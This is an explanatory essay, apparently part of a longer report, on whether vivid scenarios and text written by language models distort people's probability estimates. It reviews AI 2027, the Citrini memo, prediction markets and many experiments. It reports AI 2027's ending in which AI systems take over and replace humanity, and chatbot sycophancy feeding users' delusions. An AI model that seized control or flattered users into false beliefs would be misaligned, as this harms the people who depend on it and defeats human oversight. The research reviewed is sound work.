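In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*. It is a story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems speed up AI research until they far surpass humans. It has two endings, and in the darker one the systems take over and replace humanity. People wrote it, not a language model, but it has the features discussed so far: a long causal chain, specific dates and a great deal of detail.

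In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called AI 2027 an effective work of fiction that readers were taking too seriously. He granted that its authors were worth listening to and that the world was unprepared for advanced AI, but he objected that the scenario used thriller writing where it needed analysis. It presents a series of increasingly capable AI systems with little about how anyone would build them, and turns to the President's worries where a technical explanation should come. Marcus also saw no serious treatment of other futures, and he compared readers' reactions to the Linda problem.

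To show how unlikely the story was, Marcus assumed it needed eight independent developments and gave each a 5% chance, which he considered generous. The combined probability is about 4 in 100 billion. He concluded that the chance of AI replacing people in this way within a decade was indistinguishable from zero.

The objections to Nate Silver's six hurdles apply more strongly here. The developments are not independent, because an AI system that is very good at AI research makes the next advance more likely. If the first has a 5% chance and each of the other seven has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all eight is about 0.4%, roughly a hundred million times Marcus's figure. These numbers are as invented as his and only show how much the result depends on assuming independence. Some of his eight developments are also unnecessary, since AI could become dangerous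 without the specific technical advances in the story.

Marcus's comparison of the story with its own appendix is more persuasive. The appendix contains forecasts of when AI will surpass the best human programmers, which is only one of the things that must happen for the story to come true. By his reading, only one of the three forecasters (one of them a team) gave that at least a 50% chance by 2027, and all three accepted that it might come much later. Someone who read only the story would have missed this.

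The authors gave two reasons for writing so concretely. First, describing a whole future made them notice questions and connections they would otherwise have missed, which they compared to armed forces rehearsing a war over Taiwan. Second, they wanted to make predictions specific enough that people could later check who had been right. Specific predictions are easier to check than a vague warning about powerful AI, which can hardly turn out false, but a story without probabilities is still hard to score. If an event happens a year late, readers can't tell whether the authors were badly wrong or had always thought the date uncertain.

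Part of the confusion came from the difference between a most likely story and a median forecast. The authors have explained that 2027 was their most likely year when they published AI 2027, and that their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were somewhat later. These are consistent. Suppose a project has six stages, and each independently has a 60% chance of taking six months and a 40% chance of taking eighteen. The most likely sequence, in which every stage goes quickly, takes three years but has less than a 5% chance of happening. The median is five years, because two of the six stages will typically be slow, though nobody knows which two.

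A writer who chooses the most likely next event at every point will tend to write a future with too few delays. Each choice is defensible, but events in the finished story happen earlier than the writer's own median estimates. A chatbot that always continues with the most natural next step could do the same. Readers shouldn't assume that a scenario's author thinks an event will probably have happened by the date given.

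In November 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts sharply earlier in its "Q3.5 Timelines Update". All its forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the forecaster with the earliest date had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. They now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one leading laboratory. That estimate counts against Marcus, who had expected AI research agents to remain at the demonstration stage for years, but it doesn't show that the rest of the story will come true.

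New evidence explains the changes in the *AI 2027* team's dates better than the story does. The team had spent months picturing this future, so the research on imagination makes it fair to ask whether they talked themselves into the earlier dates. But they had moved their dates later at the end of 2025, well after they finished writing, and the story can't easily explain both changes. Its effect on the public is also hard to judge. Vice President JD Vance said that he had read *AI 2027*, but nobody knows what he thought before or what he would have thought without it. Many readers also watched AI improve during the same months, which gave them a better reason to worry than the scenario did.

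### The Citrini memo

On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", written with Alap Shah as a memo from June 2028. In the scenario, AI agents replace intermediaries and then office workers more broadly. Unemployed professionals spend less and fall behind on their mortgages, and companies under pressure respond by buying more AI. By then, unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, has fallen by 38% (Fortune, 2026).

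The preface to Citrini's piece, reproduced in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". The writers wanted to explore a neglected possibility and leave readers better prepared for unlikely disasters. Kahn and Wack would have recognised that purpose. But Citrini's readers received a single scenario, while Shell's managers had several to compare, including one without a crisis. A later section covers whether calling a piece a scenario changes what readers believe.

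American share prices fell the next day. Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that a piece of fiction had "partly caused" a fall in the market, perhaps for the first time. Investors that Monday were also reacting to a new worldwide tariff that President Trump had announced over the weekend, and fears about AI had already set off several waves of selling over the previous year.

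Even if the memo did cause some of the selling, it needn't have changed anyone's beliefs much. Suppose investors think that the events the memo describes would cut share prices by 38%, and that nothing else has changed. A rise of 2.6 percentage points in the probability of those events would then justify a 1% fall in the index today. Some investors may have sold without believing any of the memo, because they expected others to sell. Others may have learned from it how AI agents might hurt payment companies or mortgage lenders. If they had never considered this, they had reason to reconsider the risk, just as a reader who hadn't thought of drought had reason to raise an estimate for the canal.

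Within days, the large trading firm Citadel Securities published a reply by Frank Flight. He argued from current economic data, such as a rise in job advertisements for software engineers. This is good evidence that the collapse had not already begun, but weaker evidence about 2028, because the memo describes an AI boom that turns harmful only later. Fortune wrote that Citadel had "swiftly dismantled" the memo, which overstates what a few months of data can show.

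### Betting on a story

Kalshi, a company that runs prediction markets, soon offered a contract on whether the "Citrini scenario" would happen before July 2028. The price of such a contract roughly indicates the probability traders give the event. Traders first put it at around 10%, and by March, after more than $14 million of trading, at over 30%. Solflare's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?*, a listing of the same contract, showed 27% in mid-May 2026 and 31% in mid-June.

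The contract doesn't require anything like the memo's story. It pays out if at least three of five things happen:

- Unemployment exceeds 10%.
- The S&P 500 falls more than 30% from its level when the contract began.
- House prices fall more than 10% in a year in any one of six large cities.
- Labour's share of gross domestic income, the total income earned in the economy, falls below 50% in any quarter, according to the first figure released.
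- Consumer prices are lower than a year earlier.

AI isn't on the list, and an ordinary financial crisis could meet three of the conditions without AI replacing any office workers. The 31% was therefore a price for a broad outcome, not for the memo's specific chain of events, and a trader could buy the contract at 31 cents even if they thought the memo was absurd.

The labour-share condition appears to have been met. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. The rule refers to the first figure released, and this seems to be it, because the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the government agency responsible, did not publish gross domestic income for the second quarter until its second estimate (BEA, 2026). The second estimate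 for the third quarter came out on 25 November.

This was less of a leap than it sounds, because the share was already about 51% in the first quarter, according to a calculation by Greg Ip of The Wall Street Journal, cited in WSWS's *Labor share of income hits record low as corporate profits soar* (2026). The fall also had little to do with a collapse. International Business Times explains that workers weren't necessarily earning less, but profits were growing much faster than pay. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), and new claims for unemployment benefit were at their lowest for decades. Consumer prices were not falling either, having risen at an annual rate of 5.3% in the second quarter by BEA's measure.

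The contract now needs two of the other four conditions. A trader holding it in June should have raised their estimate when the labour-share figure came out, but by less than they might think. If they had previously given the contract a 31% chance and the labour-share condition an 80% chance, the new estimate could be at most 31% divided by 80%, or about 39%. The good news about growth and jobs should then lower it again. A reader who sees one line of the memo come true may find the next lines more believable, even though this one came true in a booming economy.

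The dates don't support reading the rise from 10% to over 30% as a clear case of a story changing people's probabilities. According to Octagon AI's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?*, the market opened on 25 February, three days after the memo came out, so every trader could have read the memo before the first bet. The price rose later, while the memo stayed the same. The story may have taken weeks to spread, with each new reader pushing the price up. But traders may also have noticed how close the labour share was to 50%, reacted to other economic news, or bought the contract as insurance against a crash in their own shares. If vivid writing raised the price, some of the effect was probably already present in the first quote of 10%, and there is no earlier quote to compare it with.

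## Do text written by language models change what people think is likely?

The price of the Citrini contract can't show whether a story changed traders' beliefs, because traders were also reacting to the news. An experiment can separate the two effects if researchers choose at random who reads the story. Several teams have now run such experiments with text written by language models. Most asked about something close to the probability of a future event, such as how plausible an answer is or how near a risk feels, rather than the probability itself.

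### Arguing for and against everyday answers

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, tested whether a language model could change people's minds about matters of common sense. They took 100 questions from two collections used to test AI systems, one about social situations and one about general knowledge. One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. For each question they kept the correct answer (here, a bedroom) and one wrong answer. For each answer, OpenAI's GPT-4o then wrote a short argument that it was plausible and another that it was implausible.

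People recruited online read one argument or both and rated the answer 1 (impossible), 2 (technically possible), 3 (plausible), 4 (likely) or 5 (very likely). The researchers compared these 3,000 ratings with earlier ones from people who had read no argument.

| What people read | Social, correct answer | Social, wrong answer | Knowledge, correct answer | Knowledge, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
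| No argument | 4.10 | 2.34 | 4.35 | 2.41 |
| Argument for | 3.84 | 2.81 | 3.91 | 2.86 |
| Argument against | 2.72 | 1.85 | 3.28 | 1.96 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 3.70 | 2.24 |

An argument for a wrong answer raised its rating by about 0.45 points, nearly half the distance from "technically possible" to "plausible". These arguments describe circumstances in which the answer would be right. For example, a dropped glass could bounce if it landed on a trampoline. In principle, describing such circumstances adds no evidence for the answer. The canal story similarly describes circumstances in which a closure would happen.

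Strangely, an argument for a correct answer lowered its rating. Palta and colleagues explain this with the philosopher Paul Grice's observation that people expect a speaker to give as much information as the conversation needs and no more. Someone who argues at length that a dropped glass could plausibly break therefore seems to be hinting that it might not. Readers take "plausible" to mean "at most plausible" and become less sure of something obvious.

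The answer scale may explain both results more simply. The researchers asked GPT-4o to explain why an answer was plausible, and "plausible" is also the scale's label for 3. Readers who adopted that word would move a rating of 2.3 up towards 3 and a rating of 4.1 down towards 3, which is the pattern in the table. In that case, part of the 0.45-point rise reflects the choice of word rather than a stronger belief. Testing arguments that an answer was "very likely" would help to tell these explanations apart.

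Using earlier ratings as a baseline is a weakness, since the two sets of raters may have differed. But raters also scored wrong answers 0.9 to 1.0 points higher after an argument for them than after an argument against them, and that comparison doesn't depend on the earlier ratings.

People who read both arguments rated wrong answers about the same as people who read neither. This supports asking a chatbot for the opposite story when an outcome is improbable. But ratings of correct answers still fell by about 0.7 points, so doing so could also make people doubt things they were right to be sure of.

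The researchers also gave the task to 17 language models. On average, the models raised their ratings of correct answers after a supporting argument, while people lowered theirs. A developer who used a model instead of human readers to test whether a scenario misleads people could therefore get the direction of the effect wrong.

### Letters from 2050

In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) asked 1,654 American parents to read about two versions of 2050 and then rate how likely each was on a seven-point scale. In one version the public had rejected a package of climate policies, and in the other it had supported them. Some parents read a neutral policy report. Others read the same content as letters that GPT-4 had written in the voice of a stranger living in 2050, or in the voice of their own child, whose name and age they had supplied.

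Parents who read the stranger's letters rated the hopeful future 0.42 points less likely than those who read the report (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.62). The child's letters lowered the rating by 0.30 points (0.09 to 0.51). Neither kind of letter had a clear effect on how likely parents thought the bad future was. The letters made parents feel more empathy for people living in 2050, but didn't detectably change their support for the policies or their donations to a reforestation charity.

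Picturing a future doesn't always make it seem more likely, or both ratings would have gone up. The letters made the good future seem better and the bad one worse, so the good one may have sounded too good to be true. The researchers suggest that contrasting futures can make the favourable one look harder to achieve. Contrast alone can't explain the result, because readers of the report also saw both futures. Another possible explanation comes from the experiment on the invented disease, in which people judged an illness less likely when they struggled to imagine it. The letters emphasised daily life in 2050, so they may have done little to help parents imagine how the country would get there.

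This evidence is weaker than the confidence intervals suggest. The researchers hadn't planned the analysis, and the letters scored no higher than the report on questions about how vivid and realistic the future seemed, so they weren't a strong test of vividness. The analysis also includes only parents who opened both futures, which left 659 readers of the report but 515 and 480 readers of the two kinds of letter. If the groups started at equal size, about four-fifths of the report's readers remained, compared with about three-fifths of the letters' readers. The letter readers who remained may have differed from those who didn't, perhaps in how hopeful they already were.

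### Futures that feel closer

Chatbot users often help to write the story. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar process, using a program that asks about a person's life, has GPT-4.1-mini write the beginning of a story about that person's future, and suggests continuations while the person writes the rest. In one experiment, with 1,007 participants, those who used the program wrote about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist because of cuts to science funding. In the other, with 894, they wrote about a cyberattack on satellites.

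Using the program to write a story about the risk made it feel closer than reading an expert's story did, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. The difference was more than twice as large when the comparison was with people who had used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. Writing the story also raised support for protecting satellites by 0.54 standard deviations compared with reading the expert's story, but it barely changed attitudes to science funding.

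Ashkinaze and colleagues didn't ask participants how probable a cyberattack was, and a risk can feel closer without seeming more likely. About a third of the substantive positive comments on the satellite story were about discovering how much of ordinary life, including card payments, depends on satellites. This suggests that some participants learned something that could justify changing their view of how much protection satellites need.

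Details had mixed effects. The 14-month wait was the second most common reason people gave both for the science story working and for it failing. One participant called the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". In the classic experiments, an added cause or motive often made an event seem more likely, but those additions were brief and easy to accept, while a longer story gives readers more claims to reject.

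People who knew little about a topic responded most. In the science experiment, the program's advantage over the expert's story was 0.55 standard deviations among people who knew little about science funding and 0.16 among the rest. Kestin and Soares (2026) found a similar pattern with human speakers in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which asked people for actual probabilities. They surveyed 89 people before and after a talk at Harvard about a book that Soares co-wrote, asking how likely unimpeded AI development was to lead to human extinction or severe disempowerment. Among people new to the topic, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while none of the self-described experts raised theirs and 20% lowered it. The survey had no comparison group, and newcomers had the most to learn, so the results can't show whether the talk distorted their estimates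 or improved them.

A vivid picture of the future can also change what people choose. Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, had 192 young adults name a decision they were facing, such as whether to become a doctor or an engineer. Some then talked to an AI-generated version of themselves who was 30 years older, had taken one of the two paths and spoke in a clone of their voice. They moved towards that path more often than people who had only imagined the future. Participants who met a future self for each path moved in both directions. As with cable television, the simulation may have made an option more attractive without making success at it seem more likely.

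### More reliance, same accuracy

The studies of imagined futures can't show whether people's judgments became more accurate, because nobody knows yet how those futures will turn out. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) used questions with known answers. Its 320 participants read facts about a person and judged whether that person earned more than a certain amount, or read facts about a student and judged whether the student had passed a class. Everyone also saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about 70% of the time. One group got no explanation of the prediction, and the others read one in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language.

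The explanations didn't significantly change accuracy. People followed the model's prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone, and the persuasive version had a similar but less certain effect. The extremely persuasive version didn't clearly increase reliance, perhaps because people found it overdone. In an unplanned analysis, much of the extra reliance occurred on questions where the model was wrong. Marusich and colleagues also cite research by Steyvers and colleagues, covered in a later section, on how explanations lead people to overestimate a model's accuracy.

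Participants saw the relevant facts whether or not they saw an explanation, so the explanations gave them little new information. In that respect, the experiment is a better guide than most of the others to the effect of well-written prose. But the explanations were short accounts of why a prediction was probably right, rather than stories about how something might happen. Participants also learned the correct answer after every question, while someone reading a scenario about 2029 has to wait years to learn what happened.

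Only one of these experiments with model-written text is known to have asked about future events whose outcomes researchers could check. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people a ten-question quiz and paid them for correct answers. The quiz included at least three forecasts, along with trivia and questions about illusions. Some people took the quiz alone. Others chatted with a persuader, either a paid human or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others, chosen at random.

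| Who argued | Accuracy when arguing for the right answer | Accuracy when arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| A paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

The model helped more than the human when it was right and did more harm when it was wrong. Averaging the accuracy figures for these two cases gives 68.8%, slightly below the accuracy of people who worked alone. Scenarios that a chatbot writes on request can likewise support a right or wrong outcome, because the user, not the evidence, determines which outcome they support. If users mostly ask about dramatic events, and most of those never happen, the scenarios will do more harm than good.

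These averages combine all kinds of questions, so they don't show how large the effect was for forecasts. The model was also trying to persuade people, whereas a chatbot writing a scenario usually isn't. Liu and colleagues found that part of Claude's advantage over humans may come from words such as "completely" and "totally".

A model's help can also improve people's forecasts. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a preregistered study in which an AI assistant did so even when the researchers had instructed it to be overconfident. The study didn't establish why. People may have used the assistant's information and ignored its tone, but they don't reliably recognise good reasoning when they read it. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of the reasons forecasters gave for their predictions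 had a correlation of 0.62 with a measure of length, but only 0.07 with the accuracy of the forecasts.

### Facts or storytelling?

People who change their minds after reading a model's text may be responding to its facts or to how it presents them. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) separated the two by removing one element at a time. In two experiments with 2,193 Americans, participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and then discussed it with a model that argued against it (GPT-4 in the first experiment, GPT-5.2 in the second).

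The conversations reduced belief about as much when the researchers told people that the model would try to persuade them, halved the length of its replies, or instructed it to inform rather than persuade. A single tailored message also worked about as well as a whole conversation. The effect was substantially weaker only when they told the model to persuade without facts or arguments. In their analysis of the conversations, larger changes in belief were associated with factual argument but not with storytelling.

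This makes it more likely that the information in a scenario causes much of the shift in belief. If so, the main danger is that the information is false or one-sided, and plainer writing would help little. But Costello and colleagues never assigned anyone to read a story, and people who believe a conspiracy theory have reasons that a model can answer one by one. Most people have no settled view about the Panama Canal that facts could change, so a story might influence them more.

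### Can ratings of a scenario show whether a policy works?

In *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024), Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos used people's ratings of model-written stories to assess a policy. They had GPT-4 write short stories set in the United States in 2029 about harms from AI in the media, then rewrite each story as if the transparency rules in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act applied. The researchers removed unsuitable pairs, and 234 people rated the remaining stories for severity, plausibility, the number of people affected and the effect on vulnerable groups. Judging by these ratings, the rules reduced harm to workers and to well-being but did little for security or social cohesion.

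The ratings can show which harms people find serious and which stories they find believable, but not how well the rules would work, because GPT-4 wrote the rules' effects into the story when it rewrote it. If the new version said that labels on AI-made videos calmed everyone down, readers would naturally rate the harm as less severe. More readers would make the ratings more precise, but wouldn't make the model's prediction more accurate.

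Severity is also different from probability, and a single pair of stories can't represent a change in how often something happens. Suppose a labelling rule cuts the chance of a fake video deciding an election from 10% to 2%. If the video still decides the election in the rewritten story, readers may see almost no improvement.

*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to far more policies. For political manipulation alone, the researchers had 31 possible measures, which can be combined in about two billion ways. They used a search program to try promising combinations and replaced the readers with a language model adjusted to match human ratings. The method discards a set of measures if the model rates the story implausible, but this happened less than 0.1% of the time. The researchers state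 that they measure perceived rather than actual reduction of harm, and they offer the results as a starting point for discussion, which is reasonable as long as nobody later quotes the scores as forecasts.

### Building up a speculation together

The experiments so far involved a single text or a short exchange, but some people spend weeks developing an idea with a chatbot. The Human Line Project, a support organisation, has documented almost 300 cases in which this led to great confidence in outlandish beliefs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 users who said, or whose families said, that the chatbot conversations had harmed them. The users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, the tendency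 to flatter users and agree with them.

The logs show how a user and a model can build up a belief together, each developing what the other has just written. The researchers sought out people who had come to harm and used no comparison group, so the logs can't establish how often this happens or what causes it. Many of the beliefs were about the present, such as whether the chatbot was conscious or the user had made a discovery in physics. Delusions also differ from estimates of probability because they don't change with evidence, whereas someone who gives a canal closure a 10% chance may lower that figure after it rains.

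*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that a chatbot which favours what the user already suspects can lead even a perfectly logical user to false confidence. This suggests that a user doesn't have to be vulnerable to be misled this way. Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the chatbot can still choose which truths to mention.

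In the canal example, suppose a user starts at 2% and the model supplies five true facts that point to a closure. Each fact would double the odds if the user had come across it by chance, so a user who treats the facts that way ends up at about 40%. But if the model left out five equally strong facts against a closure, the estimate should have stayed at 2%. The user's mistake is misjudging how the model chose the facts, since the facts are true and the arithmetic is correct.

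In the quiz experiment, people followed Claude less as the questions went on, particularly when it argued for wrong answers. People who had recognised one bad argument were more sceptical afterwards. Users who speculate about 2029 have fewer chances to notice the model's errors, so this protection may be weaker for them.

### False memories

Experiments have found that AI-made material can have large effects on memory, but they tested what people remembered, not what they thought was likely. In a 2024 experiment by Samantha Chan, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues, people watched a video of a robbery, and a chatbot then interviewed some of them, including some misleading questions. Immediately afterwards, these people had more than three times as many false memories as those who had no interview. In another 2024 experiment, by Pataranutaporn and colleagues, people who saw AI-generated videos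 of AI-altered images had about twice as many false recollections as those who saw the original images.

A reader who remembers months later that Panama was going to ration water, but forgets that a chatbot made this up, may treat it as news. The memory experiments make this a reasonable concern, although a scenario about 2029 can't create a false memory of the closure itself. The experiments didn't test whether such a mix-up changes anyone's forecasts.

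### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have given some people a plain list of information about a future event and others the same information as a vivid scenario written by a language model, then asked both groups how probable the event is. The study using letters from 2050 comes closest, but the parents in it read about two futures at once and answered on a seven-point scale.

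In the canal example, one group would read the eight-event story and a second would read a list of everything in it, including the possibility of protests, so that both groups had the same information. A third group would read nothing about the canal. All three would then estimate the probability that the canal closes to large ships, for any reason, for a month or more before the end of 2029. A later section describes a design.

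Suppose that the people who read nothing say 2% on average. If both the list and the story raise the average to 3.5%, the information accounts for the whole increase but may not justify it. If readers of the list say 3.5% on average and readers of the story say 6%, the extra 2.5 points come from the storytelling.

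## Do language models know how likely their own scenarios are?

A chatbot can warn readers that the canal story is unlikely only if it can judge the story's probability. The best forecasting systems built on language models now do about as well as top human forecasters on a leading test. But a model has to judge a story's probability separately from writing it, and the story can make that judgment less accurate.

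### The probability of a text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far, and the program picks one. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole text: P(text given prompt) = P(token 1 given prompt) × P(token 2 given prompt and token 1), and so on.

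Multiplying the token probabilities looks like the multiplication in the canal table, but the result has little to do with how likely a closure is. If the story is 600 tokens long and a typical token had a 50% chance, the probability of that exact text is below 1 in 10¹⁸⁰. A story about an ordinary year at the canal would have a similarly tiny probability, because it could be worded in so many ways. The probabilities of all the texts that describe a closure add up to the chance that the model writes about a closure in reply to this prompt. That chance is close to 100%, because the user asked for a closure. If the user had asked how the canal could stay open, the chance of a story about an open canal would also be close to 100%.

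If a model continued a neutral news report from 2029 a thousand times, without being asked for a scenario, the number of closures would still reflect what people write about. Newspapers put a blocked canal on the front page but rarely report that ships passed through as usual. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that text on the internet overrepresents unlikely events.

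Writing the events in order also hides how each one lowers the probability of the whole scenario. By the time the model writes about the street protests, the text already includes the dry seasons and the water rationing, so the model only needs an event that follows naturally from them. The process doesn't track the 17% chance that all the events happen. If asked, a model can calculate that figure by estimating the probability of each step and multiplying, but its estimates may be wrong.

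### What models represent internally

A model may still contain information about how likely events are, even if the probabilities it gives to sentences don't reflect it. Lepori and colleagues looked for this information using sentences that described four kinds of event: probable (chilling a drink with ice), improbable (with snow), impossible (with fire) and inconceivable (with "yesterday"). They paired sentences of two different kinds, recorded the model's internal activity at each sentence's final full stop, and averaged the differences across pairs. This average is a direction in the model's internal space, and they classified a new pair by checking which sentence lay further along it.

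In models with at least 2 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), this method separated the categories at least as well as sentence probability did, and sometimes far better. It also worked on pairs designed to be confusing, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", which contain the same words. People tended to disagree about the sentences that fell between two categories. Some of the directions tracked people's ratings of how likely an event was or how easily they could picture it.

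The sentences tested were short and described single events, and the largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading chatbots are thought to have. "Improbable" also covers both events with a 10% chance and events with a one-in-a-million chance. Every event in the canal story is possible and most are fairly ordinary, so a model could classify all eight correctly without representing how unlikely the whole chain is. Lepori and colleagues have preliminary evidence that pushing a model's activity along these directions changes what it writes. That suggests the information affects the model's output, but not that the model uses it when asked for a percentage.

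### Familiar puzzles and new ones

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave models from 2023 and 2024 classic psychology questions that mislead people. On ten questions about beliefs, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the rational answer every time, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash five times and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro twice. Larger and newer models generally did better on such questions, but on questions about preferences, such as choices between gambles, their answers were more like people's than those of smaller and older models.

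Classic puzzles are a poor test of whether a model can apply a rule, because textbooks and websites have printed them many times with their answers. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a choice and its probabilities instead of text, so that other software can act on them. Jev had to choose whether a person was more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and belong to an activist group. It answered the classic version correctly in all 500 trials, but chose the wrong answer in all 500 trials of an edited version with the same logic, and gave that answer a probability of about 97%.

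The first 500 answers were all to one question, so the researchers wrote 30 more questions. Jev answered these wrongly 54% of the time. It always got eleven of them right and always got nine wrong, and in two cases swapping the order of the options changed its accuracy from 0% to 100%. A model that applied the conjunction rule would get all 30 right in either order. Jev may have recognised the original puzzle from its training data, but Imperatrice and colleagues caution that their results don't establish this. Some other feature of the original wording could have helped.

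Familiarity with a puzzle can also mislead a model. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) altered the Linda problem by stating outright that she is active in the feminist movement, then asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or active in the movement. Although the question contains the answer, the paper includes a reply from OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, among its examples of models confusing an altered puzzle with the original.

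Jev answers at once and doesn't write scenarios, so its error rate doesn't apply to chatbots. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) gave 50 conjunction problems to five general-purpose models, and each model broke the conjunction rule in 0% to 10% of cases. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, cites another study in which GPT-5 broke the rule in 18.8% of its judgments, compared with 58.5% for people.

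Jhang wrote new character sketches so that models couldn't have seen them. In one, Tomasz spends his weekends watching birds, and the model judges how likely he is to drive a long-haul truck and belong to a birdwatching club. Models rated combinations like this and a single event, either in the same conversation or in separate ones. In four of the setups tested, including ones with GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, using separate conversations raised the combination's rating by 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points relative to the single event's. A user who asks about the canal story and a closure in separate conversations may therefore get less consistent answers than one who asks about both at once.

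Sound judgment requires more than following the conjunction rule. Cho and Koshiyama also gave the five models evidence that pointed more and more strongly in one direction over four steps. A model's estimates should move steadily in that direction, but they moved the wrong way in 27% to 47% of the tests. This result is more worrying for scenarios, because each event in a scenario is supposed to make the outcome more likely.

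### What sways a model's forecast

Asking for a forecast in the form of a story usually makes it worse. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* tested this with twelve models, all now old, on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each model forecast each question twice from the same news summaries, once by giving a probability directly and once by writing a script, set on the day the answer became known, in which Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss the question. Eleven of the twelve models scored worse with the script. The table shows Brier scores for five of the models. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

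| Model | Direct question | Script |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.135 | 0.199 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.154 | 0.184 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.181 | 0.235 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.180 | 0.269 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.192 | 0.187 |

On a second, smaller set of questions, o3's score worsened much less, from 0.138 to 0.154. With the script, the two Claude models became far too cautious, giving about 50% to events that happened about 80% of the time, so the script didn't simply make models overconfident. The prompt also insisted that the two experts are never wrong, which is an unusual instruction for a forecasting task. The study shows that fiction is a poor way to get forecasts from these models, but it didn't test whether a model forecasts worse after writing a scenario, as it would have to do when a user asks a chatbot how likely its scenario is.

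Experiments with news articles are slightly closer to this situation, because the model has the articles when it makes its estimate, just as it would have a finished story. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026), four models answered 150 questions about events in 2025, with and without up to ten news snippets per question. The news helped on finance and mostly hurt on entertainment and technology. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on entertainment fell from 68% to 40%, but that is a difference of only seven answers, because each category had 25 questions.

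One model correctly predicted that American tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June, then changed its answer after reading headlines that such tariffs were "likely". Another correctly rated the S&P 500 as unlikely to be above 6,050 on a certain day, but changed its forecast after reading several days of excited market reports. Karkar and Chopra call these errors rumour overweighting and recency bias. A scenario could have a similar effect, since it also describes an uncertain event as if it were going to happen.

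In *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026), small models moved their forecasts further when more articles repeated the same claim, whoever published them. Irrelevant numbers can also affect a model's answers. Imperatrice and colleagues mentioned the sum of two dice to Jev, then asked it to recommend a sentence for shoplifting. It recommended 6.25 months when the sum was 3 and 6.55 months when it was 9. The effect was much larger in an earlier experiment with legal professionals, whose average rose from 5.28 to 7.81 months.

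One sentence of relevant background can change a language model's estimate considerably. Cho and Koshiyama added a favourable or unfavourable sentence to descriptions of uncertain situations, for example that a company's founder had ten years of experience in the industry or had never started a company before. The estimates for the two versions differed by an average of 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Claude Sonnet. Some of this difference is reasonable, because details such as a founder's experience are evidence, but the researchers had no correct answers to compare the estimates with, so they couldn't tell how much of it was excessive.

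### Optimism, or too much of everything?

Cho and Koshiyama mainly wanted to know whether models favour good outcomes. They asked 16 models for the probability that something would succeed and, separately, for the probability that it would fail. Their score is P(success) − (100 − P(failure)), in percentage points, and they interpreted positive scores as optimism and negative scores as pessimism. Fourteen models scored between 4.2 and 16.6, while two Claude models scored −5.1 and −7.7.

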